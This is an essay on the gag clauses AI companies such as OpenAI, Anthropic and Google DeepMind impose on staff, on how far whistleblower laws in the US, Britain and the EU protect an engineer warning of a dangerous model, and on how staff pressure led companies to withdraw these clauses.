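A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars learning that one way of training a model works better than another. The finding might fit on a single page, and a rival who read it would get the benefit for free. If departing engineers could publish such findings, companies would have less reason to do the research and would probably share the results with fewer of their own staff. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues for stronger protection of insiders but counts trade secrets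 among the legitimate interests that legislators must weigh. Companies already face this risk. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, need even tighter protection. Anyone who copies them can run the model and train away its safeguards, and the company cannot get the copy back. Some technical details are similarly dangerous to release. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model help design a pathogen, publishing it could prove her point but would also give the prompt to anyone who wanted to use it.

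These are good reasons to keep training methods, weights and dangerous prompts secret. They don't obviously extend to staffing, policies or "philosophies", which OpenAI's 2024 release also covered. A critic can also usually leave out the dangerous part. The tester, for example, can say that the model failed a test on pathogens without revealing how.

These reasons for confidentiality don't support a non-disparagement clause. An engineer can call her former employer reckless without revealing model weights or training methods. If she discloses confidential information to support the charge, she breaks the confidentiality clause, so the company doesn't need a non-disparagement clause to stop her.

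One reason for wider secrecy is that staff need to be candid inside the firm. Engineers who investigate a failure have to write down who made which mistake. If they expect a newspaper to publish their memo, they may leave out the worst of it, and the next team may repeat the mistake. Secrecy could therefore make a model safer. Aviation offers some support for this argument. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots since 1976, and pilots admit errors to it partly because NASA removes their names. But NASA also publishes what it learns, so pilots' candour doesn't depend on hiding what went wrong. An AI company could similarly forbid staff to identify colleagues while letting them describe the failure.

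A company also has some reason to limit public criticism by current employees. Colleagues may stop arguing candidly with someone who ridicules them online, and a manager who speaks for the company can hardly also attack it in public. Both reasons are much weaker once the person leaves.

A bitter former employee can do great damage with a false story, but defamation law already gives the company a remedy for that. A non-disparagement clause is easier to enforce because the company need not prove that anything was false. The clause mostly adds control over true statements and honest opinions.

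### Whether an employee may sell her silence

A company needs none of these reasons if it can buy the promise. A departing engineer has no general duty to criticise her former employer, and few people would blame her for never doing so. It seems odd to let her stay silent for free but forbid her to accept $200,000 to do so, especially if she has a family to support and little to say anyway. If the law voided all such promises, companies would stop paying for them and she would lose the money.

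That defence does not fit OpenAI's old terms, because staff who refused them could lose what they had already earned. It is also weaker for Google DeepMind's clause, which many staff signed before they could know what they would want to say.

Even a fair bargain affects people who took no part in it. Suppose an engineer's warning would save the public $10 million and cost her company $3 million in delayed sales, and she would stay silent for $200,000. Any price between $200,000 and $3 million leaves both her and the company better off, so they will probably agree on one, and the public will lose $10 million. In principle the public could outbid the company, but nobody can bid for a warning without knowing it exists. Companies also have the most reason to buy silence about the warnings that would hurt them most.

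This objection justifies voiding promises that hide dangers to other people, but not every promise of silence. The public has little stake in whether a manager was rude, and some warnings are mistaken. A company that could not buy any silence might also hire fewer sceptics or tell them less. Legislators have mostly taken the narrower approach of protecting certain disclosures and leaving the rest of the contract alone.

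### Telling a regulator or a manager

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco is testing a model that her company will release next month. She finds that it can guide an unskilled user through an attack on a hospital's computers, and she thinks such an attack could kill or seriously injure about 20 people. As far as she knows, no law forbids the release. She has signed confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

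A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation and from contract terms that forbid it. Whether an employee's warning qualifies depends on where she works, what harm she fears and whom she tells.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, has one of the strongest rules against silencing contracts. Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the SEC can penalise a company for the agreement itself, even if nobody was silenced. They report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

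In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the SEC's rewards for useful tips. These can reach 30% of the penalties the SEC collects. The exit release that Vox published let signers talk to agencies, so the complaint about consent presumably concerned other agreements. OpenAI replied that it had already changed its exit process. The SEC announced no case against OpenAI in the rest of that year.

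The rule would do little for the engineer, because a danger to hospitals is not in itself a breach of securities law. If the company had told investors that it had fixed the fault, she could report that statement to the SEC. Similarly, a 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

California's SB 53, an AI law in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts to stop certain staff from reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can act on the report. The danger must come from a "catastrophic" risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The engineer expects about 20 casualties, so this protection does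 not cover her warning. A tester therefore has to estimate the casualties before she knows whether the law protects her report.

SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law's own rules, for example by departing from its published safety plan, and these reports don't require a casualty estimate. But both protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same fault would have to find protection elsewhere. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

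She would have more protection in New York, where Section 740 of the Labor Law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the employer has broken no law. She could tell a supervisor or a public body such as a regulator or legislature. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to notify the company before going to a public body, unless she reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious or another listed exception applied.

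An employee who makes a disclosure to her manager rarely breaches a non-disparagement or confidentiality clause. The legal protection still matters because the manager might dismiss her for the disclosure.

### Telling colleagues

American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board applied this protection to severance agreements in *McLaren Macomb*. A Michigan hospital had offered 11 workers severance pay if they promised not to disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms. The Board decided that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful, because its terms tended to deter workers from using their rights.

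The decision has since lost some of its force. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital but did not endorse the Board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the decision broadly. At the start of 2026 the decision was still Board precedent, but President Trump's appointees had gained a majority and could overrule it.

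Even at its strongest, *McLaren Macomb* offers limited help to safety critics. The law excludes supervisors and managers, and it covers working conditions more clearly than dangerous products. In 1953, the Supreme Court let a North Carolina television station dismiss technicians who, during a labour dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The engineer would therefore be safer complaining that 90-hour weeks are making testers ill than complaining that the model could shut down a hospital.

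### Telling a journalist

British law goes further than the American laws that cover private companies. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing or danger of certain kinds, including a likely danger to someone's health or safety. The release of an AI model does not have to be illegal for a disclosure about such a danger to qualify.

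A British engineer could take a concern to her employer, or to a body on an official list of regulators if the matter fell within that body's remit. She could sometimes tell a journalist, but only if she believed the information was substantially true and was not acting for personal gain. She would also need a recognised reason, such as having already told her employer or reasonably fearing retaliation, and a tribunal would have to find that going to the press was reasonable. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious matters.

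This rule probably voids part of Google DeepMind's lifelong clause. The rule would protect a researcher who revealed that a model endangered patients. It might not protect one who said only that military contracts are immoral, because a disclosure must convey information, not just an opinion.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 also protects some disclosures to the public. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects contractors, volunteers and former staff as well as employees, and contracts cannot waive the rights it gives. Member states apply it through their own laws.

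The directive protects people who report breaches, so a danger alone is not enough. But a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer in Paris could have reasonable grounds to think that releasing a model was a breach even if her company's lawyers considered it lawful, and she would still be protected if she were wrong.

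She would normally have to report to the authorities first and could go public if they took no appropriate action, usually within three months. Because the release is a month away, she would have to rely on an exception, such as the one for an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

### The bills before Congress

The Institute for Law and AI says the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers helped persuade lawmakers that existing law left a gap. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) to fill it, with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, among the co-sponsors. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger"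 to public safety, public health or national security.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. A finding that one model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital is specific, unlike a vague fear that AI will end badly. The leading case concerned Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who told the Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. She eventually won her job back.

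Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe under this standard, so the engineer's 20 casualties would probably be enough. Timing could still be a problem for some AI safety researchers. Someone who believes that today's training methods will produce uncontrollable systems in ten years may be right, but would struggle to show a danger as definite as a shortage of police officers.

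Under the bill, the engineer could tell a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. No contract could waive her rights. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and sue in federal court if she had no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

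The bill's supporters still see several gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They think a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response. If the engineer's manager ordered two more days of tests and then released the model, the company could say it had responded. Gitau and colleagues probably overstate the burden of proof, because the bill also protects someone who reasonably believes there was such a failure. But the company's lawyers could still argue over the wording, and removing it would do little harm.

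The bill would also help workers only after they had spoken, but workers often obey contracts that are void. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and make it unlawful to impose a clause that staff could reasonably read as a ban on reporting. This seems the most useful of their proposals.

The bill also leaves a gap around pay in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If such an engineer lost a year's pay, double back pay would come to about $557,000 if a court counted only her salary, but about $1.1 million if it also counted her equity. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets people recover vested equity, but they call the case law on unvested equity thin and contested.

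Under the bill, a company must also pay a person to count as her employer. A researcher at an outside evaluation group who tests a company's model under an unpaid partnership might therefore have no protection against that company. Staff on work visas may also have to leave the country if they are dismissed, and the bill does not mention immigration status.

Finally, the bill does not protect anyone who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect such disclosures if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, but would exclude classified information. They call protection for direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States. That could be true only of private-sector workers, because federal employees already have some protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told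 a reporter in 2003 that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert.

The last action on the bill was its referral to a committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, in June 2026. That month Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June shows senators filing amendments to that bill in bulk, each "ordered to lie on the table". In today's Senate the phrase means an amendment is waiting for someone to call it up, whereas the House of the 1830s used a similar phrase to get rid of petitions.

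In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in a dispute over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they had not settled all their differences. So the whistleblower amendment was not law by then.

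The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026, is narrower. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law related to AI. It would not protect those who report a danger that breaks no law. However, the draft would create new federal safety duties, so some releases that are lawful now might become violations that staff could report.

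It would also override many state AI laws. For that reason, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it harmful on balance as written, though the best federal framework proposed up to that time. Overriding state safety rules matters to whistleblowers because a law that protects only reports of violations covers fewer reports when there are fewer rules to violate. Whistleblower groups had already warned Congress about this in a letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published.

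The sponsors were still seeking comments on the draft when they released it. By December, Trahan was promoting a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not formally joined. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Whom the engineer may tell

The table applies each law to the engineer's warning about hospitals, supposing that she works where the law applies.

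| Law | Regulator or other authority | Manager | Journalist or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Only the SEC, about a breach of securities law | No | No |
| US labour law | Only about working conditions | Only about working conditions | Only about working conditions |
| California, SB 53 | No, unless she expects over 50 casualties or the company broke the law's rules | The same | No |
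| New York, section 740 | Yes, normally after trying to notify the company | Yes | No |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act | Yes, within the remit of a listed body | Yes | Sometimes, on strict conditions |
| EU directive | If she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | The same | The same, and normally only after official channels fail |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Yes, including Congress, if she reasonably believes the company responded badly | The same | No |
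| Draft Great American AI Act (not law) | No, if the release breaks no federal law | No | No |

The June defence-bill amendment would give her nearly the same protection as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

Official channels can work well when an official has the power to stop a release. But if the release is lawful, the regulator may be unable to act on an employee's report, and she would then need to persuade legislators or the public to change the law. The Grassley bill would protect her if she briefed a member of Congress privately, but not if she made the same case in a newspaper.

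Now suppose she leaves the company and writes an article arguing that it releases models too quickly. She relies only on published facts and reveals no trade secrets, model weights or dangerous prompts, so the company's case for silence is weakest here. The article still breaches her non-disparagement clause, and she also has the least legal help. The laws in the table were written for people who report wrongdoing or danger, and none of them clearly protects an argument about policy.

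## How staff got clauses withdrawn, compared with the petition campaign

No law clearly protects a former employee who publishes an argument about policy, so she mostly depends on the company to withdraw its clause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each withdrawn part of theirs since 2024, apparently without an order from any court or regulator. They moved much faster than the House of Representatives, which kept its gag rule for more than eight years.

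### OpenAI's retreat in May 2024

OpenAI's exit agreement required only those who signed it to keep its terms secret. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, so he could tell people that the agreement existed and what refusing it might cost him. But his refusal didn't change anyone else's contract, and OpenAI withdrew the clauses only after Piper reported in May 2024 that departing staff could lose all their vested equity.

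Sam Altman apologised the next day and invited former staff worried about their agreements to contact him. The offer was weak because an engineer who wanted to criticise the company would first have had to identify herself to its chief executive. Five days later OpenAI sent its release memo to former staff, whether or not they had signed.

OpenAI did not make the same promise to all former staff. Some of them compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post published soon afterwards. Some emails said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" at all, but someone who had worked there in 2017 was released only from the terms on disparagement and solicitation. This person wanted to announce the release, but the term against acknowledging the agreement still seemed to apply, so they kept quiet until the personnel department gave permission.

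A researcher at the evaluation group METR raised another doubt. The agreement required both sides to sign any change, and OpenAI had only sent an email. A court might well hold the company to that email, but a cautious person could not be sure it would.

OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses complicates any test of neutrality, because the company kept the clauses that look fairest. The people bound by them had probably negotiated them, so they may have been more senior than most leavers and known more. OpenAI could have released these people while keeping its own promise not to disparage them, or offered to cancel both promises. One company's exception doesn't show that mutual clauses are generally worse for critics, but it suggests that a company finds a clause easier to keep when it can call it an exchange of promises. Pinckney's even-handed wording gave northern Democrats a similar excuse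 for supporting the gag rule in 1836.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the memo, the thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

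The letter made four requests of AI companies, and they have met none of them in full.

| Request | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No contracts against criticism about risks, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | Partly met: OpenAI and Anthropic changed their standard papers, and Google changed its new British contracts |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel |
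| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Disputed: companies say they welcome open discussion, but Google's old contracts still forbid public criticism |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Not met: no leading developer is known to have promised this |

The companies have gone furthest in meeting the request that burdens them least. The fourth request would require them to give up part of their confidentiality clauses.

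It is unclear how much the first request achieves without the fourth. The METR researcher had signed OpenAI's release and could not recall ever holding back criticism for fear of a financial penalty. In this researcher's experience, three other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies: confidentiality agreements that ruled out disclosing anything learned inside, the companies' ability to make life harder for a critic's friends and collaborators, and researchers' wish to look like neutral experts. Hilton, by contrast, had signed only to keep his equity. Both accounts could be accurate, because people differ in how much money they have at stake and how they read a contract.

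### A forum accusation against Anthropic

Anthropic's severance agreements never leaked, unlike OpenAI's. The forum user who accused Anthropic of buying secret promises of silence declined to say whether the source had broken a contract by sharing the information. One participant disliked Anthropic but still worried about rewarding a broken promise, because people need to be able to trust each other with secrets.

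Readers could do little to check the accusation, because anyone who had signed might not be free to confirm it. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish admitted that it was true.

McCandlish said Anthropic stopped using the terms on 1 June, before the accusation appeared. We have only the company's word for that date, but if it is right, the accusation made the old clauses public and did not cause the company to drop them. The scandal at OpenAI is a likelier cause, since OpenAI had sent its memo only nine days earlier, though Anthropic may have been planning the change anyway.

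### Canaries

To find out who was still under a gag, the LessWrong post about OpenAI asked everyone who was free to criticise the company to say so, and called these statements "canaries". It counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported a release.

The name comes from the warrant canary. A telephone company might state on its website that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrives, the company deletes the sentence, and readers can guess why. A canary about a non-disparagement clause works slightly differently, because a gagged employee need not have posted anything beforehand. Her silence becomes more noticeable as former colleagues announce that they are not bound by such a clause.

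The method depends heavily on how many of the people who are free to speak respond. If four of ten former colleagues are under a gag and the other six all post, a reader knows which four are bound. If only three of the six post, seven people remain silent, and the chance that any one of those seven is bound is 4 in 7, or 57%.

The response at OpenAI was far lower. By the post's count, seven people had said they were not subject to the terms. If half of the 500 were free of the terms, those seven statements would mean that the chance of a silent person being bound rose only from 50% to 50.7%.

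Naming people worked better. The post listed former OpenAI staff who held senior jobs in AI policy or safety testing, some of them at government institutes, and asked whether they could judge the company freely. Three of them replied that they had never signed a non-disparagement clause, and a fourth said that OpenAI had recently released her from hers.

One critic of the post replied that officials have good reasons not to disparage a company whatever they have signed, so their silence is weak evidence about their contracts. Another commenter pointed out that companies could write future contracts to defeat canaries, perhaps even by requiring a signer to claim that she was free. This seems a smaller problem, since a company would embarrass itself by suing someone for refusing to lie.

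Canaries also reveal who is bound but not what they know. The METR researcher liked a more ambitious proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Under it, a company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of danger, and let employees attach anonymous corrections. The public would learn much more, but only if the company agreed to take part.

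### Google DeepMind in autumn 2026

Sofia Liguori tried to change Google from the inside before she broke her non-disparagement clause. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Project Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese that news articles she posted in internal channels disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", for breaking a rule against aggressive language. In April 2026 she and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive against its agreement with the Pentagon, also without success.

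After resigning in October, Liguori criticised Google openly. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who had left other jobs because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. She objected to what Google was already doing, but the same clause bound colleagues who wanted to warn about the risks of AI, so her defiance helped them too. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) mentions a second researcher who resigned that month over military work, and traces the colleagues' interest in their contracts to both resignations.

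Liguori urged other staff to speak too, telling Ette Media that the limits people perceive differ from the real ones. Nobody has reported that Google sued her, and once the press was following her, a lawsuit would have brought Google more bad publicity. Her case is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a less prominent critic would be safe, any more than John Quincy Adams's survival proved that an obscure congressman would be.

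The argument then spread inside the company, where dozens of employees joined the discussion, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the dispute. Some criticised the clause openly, while others posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. The two who spoke to the Washington Post did so anonymously because they feared the consequences.

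About two weeks after Liguori resigned, the public learned that Google had given an assurance that it does not enforce the clause against former staff. Her defiance and the press coverage probably prompted the assurance. It is less clear that they changed the new contracts, because Google said only that a recent revision had dropped the ban on criticism after employment. If the revision came before October, Google had already decided it could do without the ban. Staff are still asking Google to amend the old contracts.

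A campaign for union recognition had begun months earlier. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed the bid in a vote. The union did not poll the rest of the staff. It and another union, Unite, asked to represent about 1,000 people in London. Google replied that the process was at an early stage.

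The workers wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Their reported demands did not mention the non-disparagement clause, so the union bid probably did not cause Google's concession. A recognised union could ask Google to amend everyone's old contract at once, but unions that win recognition through the British legal procedure normally have a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. They could negotiate over anything else only if Google agreed.

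### The companies and the House compared

The table compares each withdrawal with the repeal of the gag rule.

| | House gag rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People under the ban | Members of the House, and so the petitioners they spoke for | Former staff who signed | Some former staff and some staff abroad | Many current and former staff |
| People who could object | Citizens, newspapers and defiant members | A man who refused to sign, and a reporter with leaked papers | A forum user with private information | An engineer who defied the clause, and anonymous staff |
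| Pressure that probably worked | Elections in the North | Press exposure | The scandal at OpenAI, then a public accusation | Open defiance and press exposure |
| Time from first public challenge to change | Eight and a half years | Six days after Vox's report | Removal began before the accusation | About two weeks |
| What happened to the text | Repealed | Dropped from standard papers; most former staff released | Dropped from standard agreements; old clauses not enforced against safety concerns | Dropped from new contracts after employment ends; old contracts unchanged |

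OpenAI withdrew its clause within six days of Vox exposing it, but this is less impressive given how long the threat to vested equity had lasted. The company dated it from 2019, about five years earlier. Nobody could campaign against the clause until someone revealed it, whereas Adams objected to the House gag on the day it passed and citizens could organise against it at once.

Companies also change direction quickly because management can decide alone, as Altman did. Adams needed a majority in the House, and in February 1844 he lost by one vote. But a company can bring back a clause just as easily, at least for new staff, whereas the House would have needed another majority to restore its gag rule.

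People bound by the House gag rule had more ways to fight it than OpenAI's departing staff had to fight their agreement. Members kept their seats and votes, and Adams could test the rule again with each new petition. Kokotajlo could refuse OpenAI's agreement only once, and he risked most of his family's money by doing so, while anyone who had already signed could no longer refuse.

Signatures alone did little in either setting. The House made its rule stricter while petitions kept arriving, and dropped it after northern Democrats began to fear for their seats. Google kept its Pentagon agreement despite the 600 signatures against it. But that is weak evidence of what a petition about the clause would achieve, because Google would lose far more by giving up a military contract than by amending a clause it says it does not enforce.

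An earlier petition at Google had done better. Thousands of employees signed it in 2018 to oppose Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. Google eventually abandoned the contract. But someone told Fortune (2026) that the company learned from the protest and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The antislavery societies depended on local chapters to collect signatures and later to support candidates, and the House had no power to close those chapters.

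### Press exposure and competition for staff

Perhaps changing an AI company's clauses doesn't take anything like a petition campaign, because bad press and trouble hiring hurt the company sooner. The best researchers can choose between laboratories, and they may avoid one with a reputation for gagging people. One participant in the discussion about Anthropic planned to ask every future employer about its exit terms before joining, when an applicant has the most bargaining power.

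Google's concession fits this explanation. The company changed the contracts of new employees, whom it still had to recruit, and gave everyone else an assurance. But it may also have done this because revising a template is simpler than renegotiating hundreds of signed contracts.

Competition for staff explains OpenAI's reversal less well, because the people it released from the clauses had already left. OpenAI might have worried about how future recruits would judge their treatment, but the speed of the change suggests the immediate pressure came from the press. Anthropic's timing fits either explanation, because a company that promotes itself as safety-focused had reason to avoid both similar press coverage and the loss of applicants.

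The job market is an imperfect protection for critics. Someone who moves to another laboratory is still bound by her lifelong promise. Google has also made such moves harder. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some departing staff had to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Current and former Google employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened their bargaining power since 2018. Even a sought-after researcher may care more about pay or computing power than about a clause she never expects to break.

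Press exposure doesn't always work either. Sarah Wynn-Williams remains restricted more than a year after Meta's case against her became public. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on the Orwell lecture she gave in London that November. She said she could not discuss her own case. She welcomed the British government's plan to free victims of crime and workplace harassment from non-disclosure agreements, but asked for a retrospective ban that would also let AI insiders speak.

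Meta had less reason than OpenAI to withdraw its clause. It was enforcing an old promise against one former executive, while OpenAI had threatened the earned pay of hundreds of people, including colleagues of its current engineers. Exposing a clause may work best when many current staff discover that it applies to them.

### Clauses that nobody hears about

The public learned of the withdrawals at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because somebody refused to sign, leaked, made an accusation or broke a promise. If everyone bound by a clause is too afraid to speak, even about the clause itself, nobody writes about it. A list of famous cases therefore makes clauses look easier to defeat than they are.

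For example, suppose 40 companies each have a secret clause, reporters discover five of the clauses, and four of those five companies withdraw theirs. Anyone following the news would see critics win four times out of five, but 36 of the 40 clauses would still be in force, 35 of them unknown to the public.

Nobody knows how many such clauses AI companies still have. Each company could help answer this by publishing its standard hiring and exit documents, saying how many people are still bound by older versions, and letting those people dispute its account.

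Similarly, popular accounts of the petition campaign focus on the gag rule that abolitionists defeated in the House and overlook the Senate, which shut out the same requests without such a rule.
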